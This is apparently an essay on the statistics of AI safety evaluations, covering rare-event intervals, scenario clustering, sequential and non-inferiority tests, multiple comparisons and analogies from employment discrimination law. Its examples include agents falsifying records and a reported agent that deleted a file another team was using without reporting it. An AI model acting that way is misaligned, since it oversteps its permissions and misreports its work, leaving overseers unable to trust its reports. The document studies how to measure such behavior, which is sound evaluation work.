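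They also show that a cautious limit can backfire when someone uses it in a further calculation. A screening program had tested about 13,000 healthy newborns for a rare metabolic disorder without a single false positive. Then one author's daughter tested positive. Using the rule-of-three limit as the false-positive rate, her chance of having the disorder was 1.8%, compared with 5.3% using a prior based on expert advice and 100% using the observed rate of zero. The cautious limit therefore gave the lowest probability of disease. Similarly, an evaluator who subtracts a cautiously high false-flag rate from the share of flagged transcripts will understate the true rate of misbehavior.

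*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining several cautious limits compounds their pessimism. If five behaviors are all absent from the same 10,000 runs, adding their limits gives an upper limit of 15 in 10,000 for the chance that a run shows any of them. But because no run showed any of the five, the rule of three applies directly to the combined rate and gives an upper limit of 3 in 10,000.

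When a release decision is contested, critics can object that the developer chose an informative prior to get a low estimate. This is a good reason to give the exact interval first and show the results under two or three priors beside it. If the conclusion changes with the prior, there is too little data to settle the question.

### Twenty runs of one scenario

These calculations all assume independent runs, but anything in the payment scenario that makes the agent more likely to misbehave is present in all 20 runs.

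Statisticians measure this with the intraclass correlation, ρ, which *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) defines as the share of total variance that lies between groups. It is 0 if the scenario makes no difference and 1 if every run of a scenario ends the same way. With m runs per scenario, the variance of the estimated rate is 1 + (m − 1)ρ times what it would be with independent runs. This multiplier is called the design effect. For 20 runs per scenario and a correlation of 0.1, it is 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9, so the 10,000 runs carry about as much information as 10,000/2.9 ≈ 3,450 independent ones.

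A correlation of 0.1 is plausible here. For a rare behavior, ρ is roughly the chance that another run of the same scenario is also a case, given that one run is. For each of the three cases in the payment scenario, 2 of the other 19 runs were cases, while for the fourth case, none of the other runs of its scenario were. These fractions average about 0.08, although this estimate depends almost entirely on one scenario.

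Measured correlations are often higher. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which people language models name in their answers, used about 20 runs per prompt and reports a correlation of 0.258, so its 2,400 runs gave only as much information as 407 independent ones. When models judged the same item ten times in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), the correlation was between 0.50 and 0.93, and the ten judgments gave less information than two independent ones. *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values with 225 items and 6,750 runs, is the extreme case. The researchers had set the model's randomness to zero, so repeated runs were nearly identical, and counting them separately would have made the standard errors about 5.5 times too small.

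Each additional run of the same scenario adds less information. However many times the evaluator runs one scenario, those runs can't be equivalent to more than 1/ρ independent runs, or 10 when the correlation ρ is 0.1. The 500 scenarios together therefore can't be equivalent to more than 5,000. If the evaluator instead wrote 2,000 scenarios and ran each 5 times, the total would still be 10,000 runs, but they would be equivalent to about 7,100 independent ones.

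Kaur calls putting the effective sample size straight into the interval formulas a rough shortcut and recommends a beta-binomial model, in which each scenario has its own rate drawn from a common distribution. With zero cases in 10,000 runs and a correlation of 0.1, the shortcut raises the upper limit from 3 to 8.7 per 10,000, while the beta-binomial model raises it to about 5.5. Another common remedy, the clustered standard error, works badly with so few cases. In the example it gives 4 ± 6.2 per 10,000, which again includes impossible negative rates, and Bowyer and colleagues found that such intervals contain the true value too rarely in small tests.

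Published results often omit the information readers need to make any correction. Kaur gives the example of Anthropic's report on Claude 2, an older model. For 4 of 328 prompts, the model gave at least one response judged more harmful than a fixed refusal. Anthropic sampled five responses per prompt, 1,640 in all, but did not report how many were harmful. Readers can calculate an interval for the share of prompts that sometimes produce harm (0.33% to 3.09%), but not for the share of responses that are harmful, which is closer to what users encounter.

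Clustering also makes the overall rate of 0.04% misleading, because it describes neither the payment scenario nor the other 499. The payment scenario had 3 cases in 20 runs, or 15%, with an exact interval from 3% to 38%. The others had 1 case in 9,980 runs, or 0.01%. If the four cases had fallen at random among the 10,000 runs, the chance of three sharing a scenario would be about 1 in 70,000, so the difference between scenarios is almost certainly real. Rerunning the payment scenario would probably give a rate below 15%, but even 3% would be alarming for a company whose agents handle duplicate payments every day.

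### Showing that a behavior is rare enough

Developers often want to claim that a model doesn't do something, or does it too rarely to matter. *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) treats this as a one-sided test. The test assumes that the true rate is at or above a tolerable rate, which is the highest frequency the decision-maker will accept and is fixed before testing. The evaluator rejects this assumption only if the chance of seeing so few events at the tolerable rate would be 5% or less. A test with too few trials therefore can't support a claim of safety, even if it finds no events.

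Suppose the tolerable rate for falsified records is 1 in 1,000. At that rate, 10,000 runs would produce 10 cases on average, and the chance of seeing 4 or fewer is 2.9%, so the model passes. If the tolerable rate is 1 in 2,000, the chance of seeing 4 or fewer is 44%, and the model fails. The pass at 1 in 1,000 also assumes the runs are independent. After a rough correction for clustering, the data no longer rule out that rate.

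The number of runs required depends on how many cases occur. It is 3.0 divided by the tolerable rate if there are none, 4.7 divided by that rate if there is one, and 9.2 divided by it if there are four. A test that allows no cases will also fail many acceptable models. If the tolerable rate is 3 in 10,000, a model with a true rate of 1 in 10,000 has a 37% chance of completing 10,000 runs without a case. A test with 30,500 runs that allows up to four cases would pass the same model about 81% of the time, with the same protection against passing an unacceptable one.

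Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their methods to published data and found that several widely cited evaluations were too small for the thresholds implied by the accompanying policy claims. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 trials without an event, but the largest of the eight test sets in Kaur's analysis, SafetyBench, had 2,100 questions.

Running many trials isn't enough if the test rarely brings out the behavior even in a model prone to it. Kaur recommends a positive control, which means running the same test on a model known to have the capability. If that model also shows no cases, finding none in the new model is very weak evidence that the behavior is rare. Kaur says developers routinely build suitable models but almost never report the results.

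Large tests are expensive, so evaluators want to stop as soon as the answer is clear. The naive way is to check the result and add more runs if it isn't good enough, but this gives an unsafe model extra chances to pass. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025), on automated driving, describes this problem as optional stopping. Suppose the true rate is exactly 3 in 10,000, which is too high to pass. The evaluator plans 10,000 runs and will pass the model if no cases appear, but extends the test to about 15,800 runs if one case appears, and to 21,000 if there are two by then. Each check alone would pass the model 5% of the time, but together they pass it about 9% of the time.

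Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test lets the evaluator check the results after every run without this problem. The evaluator compares two rates, say 1 and 3 in 10,000, and tracks how many times more probable the results so far would be at the lower rate than at the higher one. Each clean run multiplies this ratio by about 1.0002, and each case divides it by 3. The test ends in favor of the lower rate when the ratio reaches 16, and in favor of the higher rate when it falls to 0.21. These limits correspond to a 5% chance of wrongly passing a model with the higher rate and a 20% chance of wrongly failing one with the lower rate.

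If no cases occur, the test ends after about 13,900 runs. Each case adds about 5,500 runs, and the test ends in failure if two occur in the first 3,000. For a model with a true rate of 1 in 10,000, the test takes roughly 21,000 runs on average, compared with 30,500 for the fixed test. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi report that their version needs up to 40% fewer trials on average when the capability is absent.

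Clustering matters here too, because 20 clean runs of one harmless scenario would raise the ratio too quickly. The evaluator can at least run the scenarios in random order and use a method that accounts for correlation between runs of the same scenario. In simulations of clustered data, *Robust Sequential Hypothesis Testing with Generalized Estimating Equations* (2026) found that naive repeated testing produced far too many false positives. Adjusted stopping limits kept the false positive rate between 4.7% and 6.9% in complete data, close to the intended 5%.

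Evaluators also test for many behaviors at once. If they test 20 separately at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false claim of absence can be far above 5%. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by 20, which only doubles the number of clean runs required for each behavior, from about 3 divided by the tolerable rate to about 6 divided by that rate. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also provide a Simes correction, which ranks the p-values and relaxes the cut-off at each step up the ranking. It can reach significance when Bonferroni does not if several behaviors give fairly strong evidence. Correction matters when a developer publishes a list of behaviors it has shown to be absent. If a release instead requires all 20 to pass, testing each at 5% is enough, because a model with one intolerable behavior must still pass the test for that behavior.

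### Behaviors and scenarios nobody listed

Finding none of 20 listed behaviors in testing leaves open whether the model does something not on the list. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (Colombi, Beraha and colleagues, 2026) addresses a version of this question from ecology and genetics: after sampling many sites or patients, how common could the most common unseen species or mutation be?

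If all M possible kinds of misconduct are known, a simple 95% upper limit on the rate of each kind unseen in n independent runs is ln(M/0.05)/n. The limit holds for all the unseen kinds at once. When M is 1, this is the rule of three. With 10,000 runs, the limit is 6.9 per 10,000 for 50 kinds and only 9.9 per 10,000 for 1,000 kinds. Replacing M with the number of kinds that did not appear would make the limit fail too often, because the same data determined that number. Colombi and colleagues derive a tighter limit that uses the observed counts without this problem.

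The limit may not hold if the list could be endless, and Colombi and colleagues prove that no useful limit fixed in advance can then hold in every case. Even if each possible behavior were fairly common, there could be so many that some would probably fail to appear. The observed counts help because, with that many fairly common behaviors, many different ones would appear in the transcripts. Colombi and colleagues use these counts to build limits for endless lists and a rule for stopping once every unseen possibility is probably rarer than a chosen threshold. In an AI evaluation, somebody would still have to recognize an unfamiliar behavior as misconduct when it first appeared.

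These limits also assume that further runs resemble the earlier ones. An agent might falsify records only when a manager has threatened to shut it down, and if none of the 500 scenarios includes such a threat, repeating them won't reveal the behavior. As *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) points out, test results support statistical predictions about tasks from the same set, but real tasks don't come from a standardized set. Kaur compared the wording of two public safety tests with 9,089 real user queries and found that prompts within the tests were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. A test of deliberate attacks should differ from ordinary use, so this isn't necessarily a flaw.

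Wu, Sima and Szpankowski (2026) show in *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* that the number of tests needed to estimate a model's average performance across many unrelated settings grows in proportion to the number of settings. If the settings overlap enough for one pool of test cases to represent them all, the number of tests grows only with the logarithm of the number of settings. They also prove that testing from the outside generally can't guarantee that a model behaves correctly in every possible case, because all its errors could be in cases that nobody tried.

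If the 500 scenarios are a random sample from a described population, such as all combinations of a set of tasks, mistakes and permissions, the evaluator can make a modest claim about new ones. The scenario then becomes the unit of analysis, which also avoids the clustering problem. Two of the 500 produced at least one confirmed case in 20 runs, so the exact interval for the share of scenarios in that population that would do the same is 0.05% to 1.4%. If the evaluator wrote whatever scenarios came to mind, the interval has no clear meaning beyond the scenarios on the list, because they were not sampled from such a population.

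## Comparing two models when events are scarce

If the new model has four confirmed cases and the previous model has one, the evaluator can't tell from those counts whether the new model is worse. But the counts do limit how much worse it could be, and the evaluator can use them to work out how many more runs would give an answer.

### Fisher's exact test on five cases

Fisher's exact test is the usual choice for small counts. The evaluator treats the total of five cases as fixed and works out how they would divide between the models by chance. If both models are equally prone to falsify records and have had the same number of runs, each case is like a coin toss. Five tosses have 32 equally likely outcomes. The new model gets four cases in five of these outcomes and all five in one, so its chance of getting four or more is 6/32, or about 19%. A two-sided test also counts results this lopsided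 in the other direction, which gives a p-value of about 0.375.

The clean runs hardly affect this calculation, because almost all the evidence about which model is worse comes from the cases. If each model had a million runs, four cases against one would give almost the same p-value.

If the previous model had no cases, five in the new model would give a p-value of 2/32, or 0.0625, which is not significant. Six would be significant, with a p-value of 0.031. If the previous model had one case, significance would require eight in the new model. With a one-sided test, which tests only for an increase, five cases against zero would be significant, but the evaluator has to choose this test before seeing the results.

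Much of the uncertainty comes from the previous model's single case. If its rate were known to be exactly 1 in 10,000, a new model with the same rate would produce four or more cases in 10,000 runs only 1.9% of the time. So if the previous model is still available, running more tests on it too is worthwhile.

The coin-toss argument treats the five cases as separate tosses, although three of them came from the payment scenario. Anthropic recommends comparing models question by question, since both face the same questions. With so few cases, the evaluator can calculate an exact p-value by swapping the two models' results within scenarios. Suppose the previous model's case came from a third scenario. The new model then had three more cases in one scenario, one more in another and one fewer in the third. If the models don't differ, each difference was equally likely to go the other way, which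 gives eight equally likely combinations. In six of them, the total gap is at least three cases in either direction, so the p-value is 0.75.

With this method, a result can't reach significance unless the models differ in at least six scenarios. Six cases from the new model and none from the old would give a p-value of 0.031 if each came from a different scenario, but 1.0 if they all came from the same one. If they all came from one scenario, the new model might well be worse in that scenario, but there would be almost no evidence that it is worse in general.

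### How many runs a comparison needs

A standard formula gives the number of runs per model needed to detect a rise from rate p₁ to rate p₂, when both are small:

n ≈ 7.85 × (p₁ + p₂) / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 7.85 corresponds to a two-sided 5% threshold and 80% power. For a rise from 1 to 4 in 10,000, the formula gives about 44,000 runs per model, which would produce about 22 cases across the two models. Fisher's test needs a few thousand more runs per model because, with small counts, it is stricter than its nominal 5% threshold.

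| True rise, per 10,000 runs | Runs per model |
|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 236,000 |
| 1 to 4 | 44,000 |
| 1 to 10 | 11,000 |

These figures assume independent runs. If the evaluator runs each scenario 20 times, the design effect of 2.9 would raise the 44,000 runs to about 128,000. Using the same scenarios for both models can offset some of this increase. On popular benchmarks, Anthropic finds that the correlation between two leading models' scores on the same questions is typically between 0.3 and 0.7. A correlation of 0.5 halves the number of questions needed. It is hard to tell from failures in two or three scenarios whether the two models' rare failures are as strongly correlated.

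Anthropic also suggests using power calculations to decide whether a comparison is worth running. Here, another 10,000 runs per model would probably not settle the question. Comparing the models on the payment scenario alone, where the behavior is common, would take far fewer runs. If the new model falsifies records there 15% of the time and the previous one 5%, about 140 runs of each would give 80% power.

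This answers a narrower question, and the choice of scenario is biased against the new model because the evaluator picked it after seeing that model fail there. The evaluator should also rerun the scenario in which the previous model failed, and count only the new runs.

### What "not significant" leaves open

If the new model falsifies records 4 times in 10,000 runs and the old model once in 10,000, the rate ratio is 4, with a 95% interval from 0.4 to 197. The new model could therefore falsify records less than half as often as the old one or almost 200 times as often, so it would be a mistake to report "no difference". To calculate the interval, the evaluator first finds the exact interval for the new model's share of the cases, which for four out of five is 28% to 99.5%. Dividing each limit p by 1 − p then gives the limits for the ratio. The difference between the two rates is 3 per 10,000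 runs, with an interval from about −2 to 9.

A more useful report would give the ratio with this interval and add that the test was too small to show whether the new model is worse.

A recent safety result had the same problem. *PresenceBench* (Arroyo Gallego, Ruiz Moreno and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four language models give better answers when told about the user's state, such as how focused the user is and how much complexity they can handle. In one version, the models also received instructions on how to adapt. Human raters checked 360 cases, 72 for each of five versions, for answers below a minimum safety standard. In one scenario, a user develops weakness on one side of the body and trouble speaking, and an answer fails if it suggests waiting until tomorrow.

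Six of 72 answers failed with the instructions, compared with 1 of 72 with no information about the user. The gap is 6.9 percentage points, with an interval from −0.6 to 15.7, and Fisher's test gives a p-value of 0.116. Arroyo Gallego and colleagues call the result "hypothesis-generating" and do not claim that the instructions made the models less safe.

That description seems right, as long as somebody tests the hypothesis. The mechanism is plausible, since a model told that its user can't handle much might soften an urgent warning. A follow-up would also take few resources. If the true rates are close to the observed ones, about 150 cases per version, roughly twice as many as in the study, would give 80% power. The researchers had not calculated in advance how large a difference they could detect.

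### Making the developer show that the new model is no worse

An ordinary comparison assumes that the two models are equally safe unless the data show otherwise, so a small test favors the developer. A non-inferiority test instead assumes that the new model is worse by at least a set margin, and the developer has to disprove this. The test against a tolerable rate shifts the burden of proof in the same way for a single model.

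Suppose the margin is a fourfold rise, so the new model passes only if a one-sided 95% upper limit on the rate ratio is below 4. With 4 cases for the new model and 1 for the other, that limit is about 97, so the new model fails. It would have failed even with no cases, because 0 against 1 still gives an upper limit of 19. If neither model had any cases, the data would give no information about the ratio.

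If both models falsify records at a true rate of once in 10,000 runs, the developer needs about 90,000 runs of each model for an 80% chance of passing such a test with a fourfold margin. With a twofold margin, the developer needs more than 250,000 runs of each.

The margin can also be a difference between the two rates. A developer might have to show that the new model's rate is no more than 10 per 10,000 above the old one's. When the old rate is close to zero, this is almost the same as showing that the new model's rate is below 10 per 10,000, which takes about 3,000 clean runs. This test needs far fewer runs because its requirement is much weaker, and a model could pass even if it falsifies records several times as often as its predecessor.

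The evaluator and developer should agree on the margin before the test, whatever it is. They also need to watch for gradual decline over several releases. If each model may show the dangerous behavior up to twice as often as the one before, the fifth successor could show it 32 times as often as the original. Comparing every model with the same early one would prevent this, and so would setting a fixed maximum rate.

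Arroyo Gallego and colleagues applied the same reasoning to cost. Their instructions cut the price of answering single questions by 22% to 47%, depending on the model. They declined to call this a gain in efficiency because they had not shown that the answers were at least as correct as before. This caution was reasonable because, in a separate comparison, answers written with instructions for the user's actual state had a pass rate on the correctness check 6.7 percentage points lower than answers written with instructions for the wrong state.

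### Testing fifty behaviors at once

The evaluator probably tests for many behaviors besides falsifying records. With 50 behaviors and a 5% threshold for each, two or three would show a significant difference on average even if the models were identical. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one such result is 92%. The Bonferroni correction lowers the threshold for each behavior to 0.05/50, or 0.001. The table shows how many cases the new model would need to have to be judged significantly worse, assuming equal numbers of runs.

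| Cases in the previous model | Needed at 0.05 | Needed at 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 11 |
| 1 | 8 | 14 |
| 2 | 10 | 17 |
| 4 | 13 | 21 |

The case for strict correction is that it reduces false alarms, which use up reviewers' time and may hold back a model that is no worse than the last one. Without correction, anyone who wants to criticize a model can also search a long list of behaviors for the one that happened to rise most.

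The case against the correction is that it hides real harms. A test with 44,000 runs per model has roughly 80% power to detect a rise from 1 to 4 in 10,000 at the usual threshold, but less than 33% at the corrected one. The correction also makes the verdict on falsified records depend on what else the evaluator tested. Six cases against zero would be significant if falsified records were the only behavior tested, but not if the evaluator also tested for 49 kinds of formatting fault. A developer could make any bad result statistically insignificant by adding enough harmless behaviors to the list.

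For rare behaviors, the second argument seems stronger, because the correction addresses a problem that hardly arises. The figure of two or three false alarms applies to behaviors common enough for the test's false alarm rate to reach 5%. If all 50 behaviors occurred once in 10,000 runs in both models, Fisher's test would produce fewer than 0.05 false alarms on average across the list.

A sensible compromise is to screen loosely and then confirm on fresh runs. The evaluator could, for example, follow up any behavior with a one-sided p-value below 0.2. Falsified records, with a p-value of 0.19, would qualify. With 10,000 runs per model, this screen would detect a true rise from 1 to 4 in 10,000 about half the time, compared with one time in ten for the ordinary test. If all 50 behaviors had an unchanged rate of 1 in 10,000, only about two would qualify by chance.

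The evaluator then runs both models again on the behaviors that qualified and tests only the new runs, applying a strict correction for the number of those behaviors. If three qualified, the threshold is 0.05/3, or about 0.017. For the payment scenario, with true rates of 15% and 5%, the lower threshold raises the number of runs needed from about 140 to about 190 per model.

With this approach, confirmation takes few runs only if the cases are concentrated in a few scenarios. If the behavior occurs rarely in every scenario, the evaluator again needs tens of thousands of runs. Even if the second round finds no significant difference, the confirmed cases from the first still need investigating.

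*PresenceBench* shows how much the choice of comparison matters. Arroyo Gallego and colleagues used Holm's method, a less strict version of Bonferroni that multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of comparisons, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on. This raised the p-value for the instructions from 0.116 to 0.579. But their counts differ more by model than by version. DeepSeek's model failed in 8 of 90 cases and OpenAI's in none of 90, which gives a p-value of about 0.007 in Fisher's test. Four models make six possible pairs, and multiplying the p-value by six gives about 0.04. The evidence is weaker than this figure suggests, because each model's 90 cases came from at most 30 scenarios, but the difference between these two models is still better supported than the one the researchers tested.

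### Which gaps in a public ranking are secure

Public rankings lead readers to make many comparisons at once. The AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to rank 20 models by how often their agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The scores range from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one example from *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), an agent had to free up space in shared storage. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

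According to Faisal, the test has 25 scenarios, and Gray Swan runs each variant of a scenario five times, so each model gets at least 125 runs. The true number is probably higher, because some scores, such as 1.1% and 4.1%, are not multiples of 0.8%, as they would be with exactly 125 runs. But any extra runs don't seem to have added much precision. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1% with an interval from 1.2% to 7.8%, about as wide as 125 to 140 independent runs would give. The p-values in the next table therefore assume 125 independent runs per model.

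| Models compared | Cheating rates | Approximate p-value |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.8% and 4.1% | 0.2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Neon | 4.1% and 8.0% | 0.3 |
| Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash | 50.9% and 62.8% | 0.08 |
| Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 8.0% and 18.6% | 0.02 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon | 0.8% and 8.0% | 0.01 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Opus 5 | 4.1% and 14.1% | 0.01 |
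| Gemini 4 Neon and Grok 4.7 | 8.0% and 50.9% | far below 0.001 |

Twenty models make 190 pairs, so a Bonferroni correction for every pair would lower the significance threshold to about 0.00026, and only the last gap in the table would remain significant. That threshold is about right for someone who reads down the whole ranking looking for differences, but too strict for someone who had planned just one comparison, such as whether Opus 5.5 cheats less than its predecessor, Opus 5.

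The other concern is that a model's cheating may be clustered in a few scenarios. Gray Swan averages the cheating rate over 25 scenarios, so Neon's 8.0% could mean that it cheats 20% of the time in ten scenarios or every time in two. If it cheats in only two, a different choice of scenarios could easily have given Neon the same score as Astra. The two highest scores can't have come from a few scenarios. Grok 4.7 must have cheated in at least 13 of the 25 to average 50.9%, and Gemini 3.8 Flash must have cheated in at least 16 to reach its higher average.

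These two models therefore clearly cheated far more than the leaders on this test. The order among the leaders is much less certain. If the published rates for Astra and Opus 5.5 are their true rates, a comparison would need about 340 independent runs of each model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between them.

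## Significance tests and size cut-offs in employment discrimination law

Like AI evaluators, US courts have long had to decide when a difference between two rates is large enough, and unlikely enough to be chance, that someone must account for it. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits employment discrimination based on race, color, religion, sex or national origin. An employer can violate it unintentionally by using a rule that looks neutral but excludes many more people from one group than from another. Lawyers call this adverse impact or disparate impact.

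The Supreme Court first recognized disparate-impact claims in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). As the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) recounts, the employer required a high school education or a passing score on a general intelligence test. These requirements excluded black applicants and employees more often than white ones, and neither was significantly related to doing the job well.

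A claim goes through up to three stages, and the statistics matter most at the first. First, employees must show that a particular practice causes a difference between groups. The employer can then defend the practice as related to the job and necessary for the business. If that defense succeeds, the employees can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an alternative that would meet its needs with less adverse impact. A difference that passes the first stage therefore forces the employer to justify the practice, but doesn't by itself make the employer liable.

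### Two measures of a difference

In 1978, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, and three other federal agencies adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. Under the Guidelines' four-fifths rule, the agencies generally treat a group's selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. Kayatta (2014), in *Jones v. City of Boston*, gives the example of an employer that hires 20% of white applicants and 14% of black applicants. The ratio is 0.70, which is evidence of adverse impact under the rule.

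The other measure is a significance test. In *Castaneda v. Partida* (1977), a case about discrimination in choosing jurors, the Supreme Court said that a social scientist would doubt that a selection was random if the result differed from the expected number by more than "two or three standard deviations". Courts use "standard deviation" for what statisticians usually call the standard error. Two standard deviations correspond to a p-value of about 0.05, and three to about 0.003. Kayatta points out that "more than two or three" means at least more than two. Most federal courts have settled on 1.96 standard deviations, the usual 5% threshold.

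The four-fifths rule doesn't account for chance, so in small samples it often indicates adverse impact where there is none. Suppose an employer has 10 applicants from each of two groups, and every applicant has a 50% chance of being hired. The rule would indicate adverse impact against one group or the other 56% of the time. With 100 applicants from each group, this falls to about 11%. But if each of those applicants has only a 10% chance of being hired, it rises to about 59%, because there are only about 10 hires in each group. As with the comparison of two models, the reliability of the ratio depends much more on the number of events, in this case hires, than on the number of people.

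Significance tests have the opposite weakness of flagging trivial differences in large samples, like the evaluator's stray symbols in headings. Kayatta considers an employer that promotes 9.1% of its black employees and 9.9% of its white employees. The difference would be statistically significant with about 10,300 employees in each group, even though the ratio of the two rates, 0.92, easily satisfies the four-fifths rule.

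Under the Guidelines, a difference too small to break the four-fifths rule can still count as adverse impact if it is "significant in both statistical and practical terms". A larger difference may not count if it is based on small numbers and isn't statistically significant. But the Guidelines don't define practical significance, and courts disagree about whether employees have to prove it.

### Jones v. City of Boston

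*Jones* is the most useful case for an evaluator because it involved rare events. Boston's police department tested officers' and cadets' hair for drugs every year. Between 1999 and 2006, 55 of 4,222 tests of black officers and cadets (1.3%) were positive for cocaine, compared with 30 of 10,835 tests of white officers and cadets (0.28%). Officers could ask for a second test, and a doctor checked whether they had received cocaine during a medical procedure. If neither cleared them, the department dismissed them unless they agreed to treatment and an unpaid suspension of 45 working days.

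Ten black plaintiffs, seven of them dismissed officers, denied using cocaine and sued. Their experts said that black people tend to have more melanin in their hair, that cocaine binds to melanin, and that the test couldn't distinguish drug use from contact with cocaine in the environment. The department's experts replied that many studies had validated hair testing, and that urine and blood tests produced similar racial differences. The court didn't have to resolve this dispute at the first stage, which concerns only whether the results differ by race.

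The two sides described the same results differently. Black officers passed 98.7% of their tests and white officers passed 99.7%. The ratio of the pass rates is 0.99, but the ratio of the failure rates is 4.7. The gap is one percentage point, or 7.14 standard deviations by the department's own calculation. JD Supra's *Case Alleging That Hair Follicle Drug Testing Has Disparate Impact on African-Americans* reports that the trial court thought a one-point difference in pass rates was too small to be practically significant, and ruled for the city. The court had relied on the four-fifths rule. To break that rule on pass rates, black officers would have needed more than 850 positive tests instead of 55.

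The next table gives the results for five of the eight years. The ratios are calculated from the counts, and the standard deviations come from the court's opinion.

| Year | Black officers: positive/tests | White officers: positive/tests | Ratio of failure rates | Standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | 15/521 | 10/1,491 | 4.3 | 3.43 |
| 2001 | 3/530 | 3/1,404 | 2.6 | 0.81 |
| 2003 | 6/529 | 3/1,260 | 4.8 | 2.01 |
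| 2005 | 3/529 | 1/1,289 | 7.3 | 1.43 |
| 2006 | 5/522 | 2/1,289 | 6.2 | 1.95 |
| All eight years | 55/4,222 | 30/10,835 | 4.7 | 7.14 |

Black officers tested positive at a higher rate in all eight years, but the difference was significant at the 5% level in only three. In 2005 their rate was about seven times as high, but the difference was well short of significance because there were only four positive tests. The difference was counted as significant in 2003 but not in 2006, although the ratio was higher in 2006. Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of about 0.02 for both years. With so few positive results, the choice of statistical test can determine whether a difference counts as significant.

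The department objected to combining the years because it had tested many of the same officers repeatedly, so the tests weren't independent. The court declined to consider this argument because the department had barely developed it, but the argument probably wouldn't have changed the outcome. Repeated testing overstates the evidence if the positive results cluster in a few people, as three of the evaluator's four cases cluster in one scenario. If each positive test came from a different officer, counting officers instead of tests would leave the gap at more than seven standard deviations. Even if every officer who tested positive had done so twice, the gap would be about five standard deviations.

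### Why the court refused a size requirement

The First Circuit appeals court reversed the trial court on the first stage. It held that a statistically significant difference was enough, without proof of practical significance. Judge Kayatta nevertheless took the arguments for a size requirement seriously. The Guidelines refer to practical significance. Adverse-impact law is meant partly to expose hidden discrimination, and an employer is unlikely to have intended a difference so small that only a statistician would notice it. It is also hard to be sure that an alternative would reduce an already tiny effect, so trying to remove it might make matters worse.

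The main argument against requiring practical significance was that nobody could say what it meant. Statisticians have a generally accepted convention for statistical significance but none for practical importance. A judge might call a difference practically significant if it seemed large enough to justify a lawsuit. Juries would struggle to apply such a standard, and employers and employees couldn't predict the result.

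The four-fifths rule sets a numerical cut-off, but Kayatta showed that it produces absurd results. For example, a police department with 500 black officers and 1,200 white officers might dismiss 90 black officers and no white ones. If being selected means keeping the job, the selection rates are 82% and 100%. Their ratio is 0.82, so the department complies with the rule. If being selected means being dismissed, the rates are 18% and 0%, and the department breaks the rule. But under that definition, dismissing a single black officer and nobody else would also break it.

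The result also depends on how common the outcome is. If the same department gave a raise to 12 of its white officers (1%) and 3 of its black officers (0.6%), it would break the rule, even though the difference in raises would affect far fewer people, and less severely, than the 90 dismissals. And the rule treats the dismissal of 1 black employee in 9 the same as the dismissal of 100 in 900, although the larger numbers are much better evidence that the difference will persist.

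Kayatta doubted that any single measure of size could work, because practical significance also depends on what happens to people. A small rise in mild side effects might not make a drug unsafe, but the same rise in deaths could justify withdrawing it. Similarly, firing police officers for drug use harms them more than one part of a promotion test does.

The court also thought that other parts of the law would stop most trivial claims. Small differences reach significance only in large samples, which employees often don't have. An employer can still justify a useful practice, and employees who rely on a large sample must then show with equal confidence that their alternative would have less impact. In Boston, if an alternative test had halved the positive rate among black officers, the department would have needed about 2,700 results from it, or about five years of annual tests, to have an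 80% chance of detecting the improvement. Kayatta saw little reason to keep a practice that doesn't serve a sufficient business need merely because it harms few people.

The appeals court sent the case back to the trial court to consider these later stages. According to DCI Consulting's *Jones et. al. v. Boston Police Department*, the trial court ruled for the city again, and the First Circuit later agreed that the test was related to the job. JD Supra reports that the First Circuit still let the case proceed.

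### The case for requiring both tests

Other courts give more weight to the size of a difference. In *Waisome v. Port Authority* (1991), the Second Circuit found that a statistically significant disparity did not show adverse impact because it was "of limited magnitude". Maatman and Riley (2014), writing for employers, noted that *Jones* set the First Circuit apart from other appeals courts, notably the Tenth Circuit. According to the Federal Judicial Center's reference manual for judges, there is no reason to worry about the statistical significance of a negligible disparity. Legal scholars have also taken this side, including Stenger (2015) in *The First Circuit Strikes Out in Jones v. City of Boston*.

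The court's main argument was that practical significance has no agreed definition. That is true, but statistical significance doesn't provide one either, because it depends on the amount of data as well as the size of the difference. A court that applies only the 5% threshold is still using a size cut-off, one that falls as the employer gets bigger. An employer with tens of thousands of staff could have to justify the gap between 9.1% and 9.9%, while a small employer might not have to justify a fourfold difference.

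The later stages that the court relied on can dispose of a trivial difference in a large sample, because the employer gets a chance to defend the practice. But employees with a large difference in a small sample never get past the first stage. If the Boston plaintiffs had been limited to the data for 2005, they would have lost at that stage, despite a sevenfold difference. On the facts of *Jones*, though, the court seems to have reached the right answer, because the difference was far too large to be chance and people were losing their jobs.

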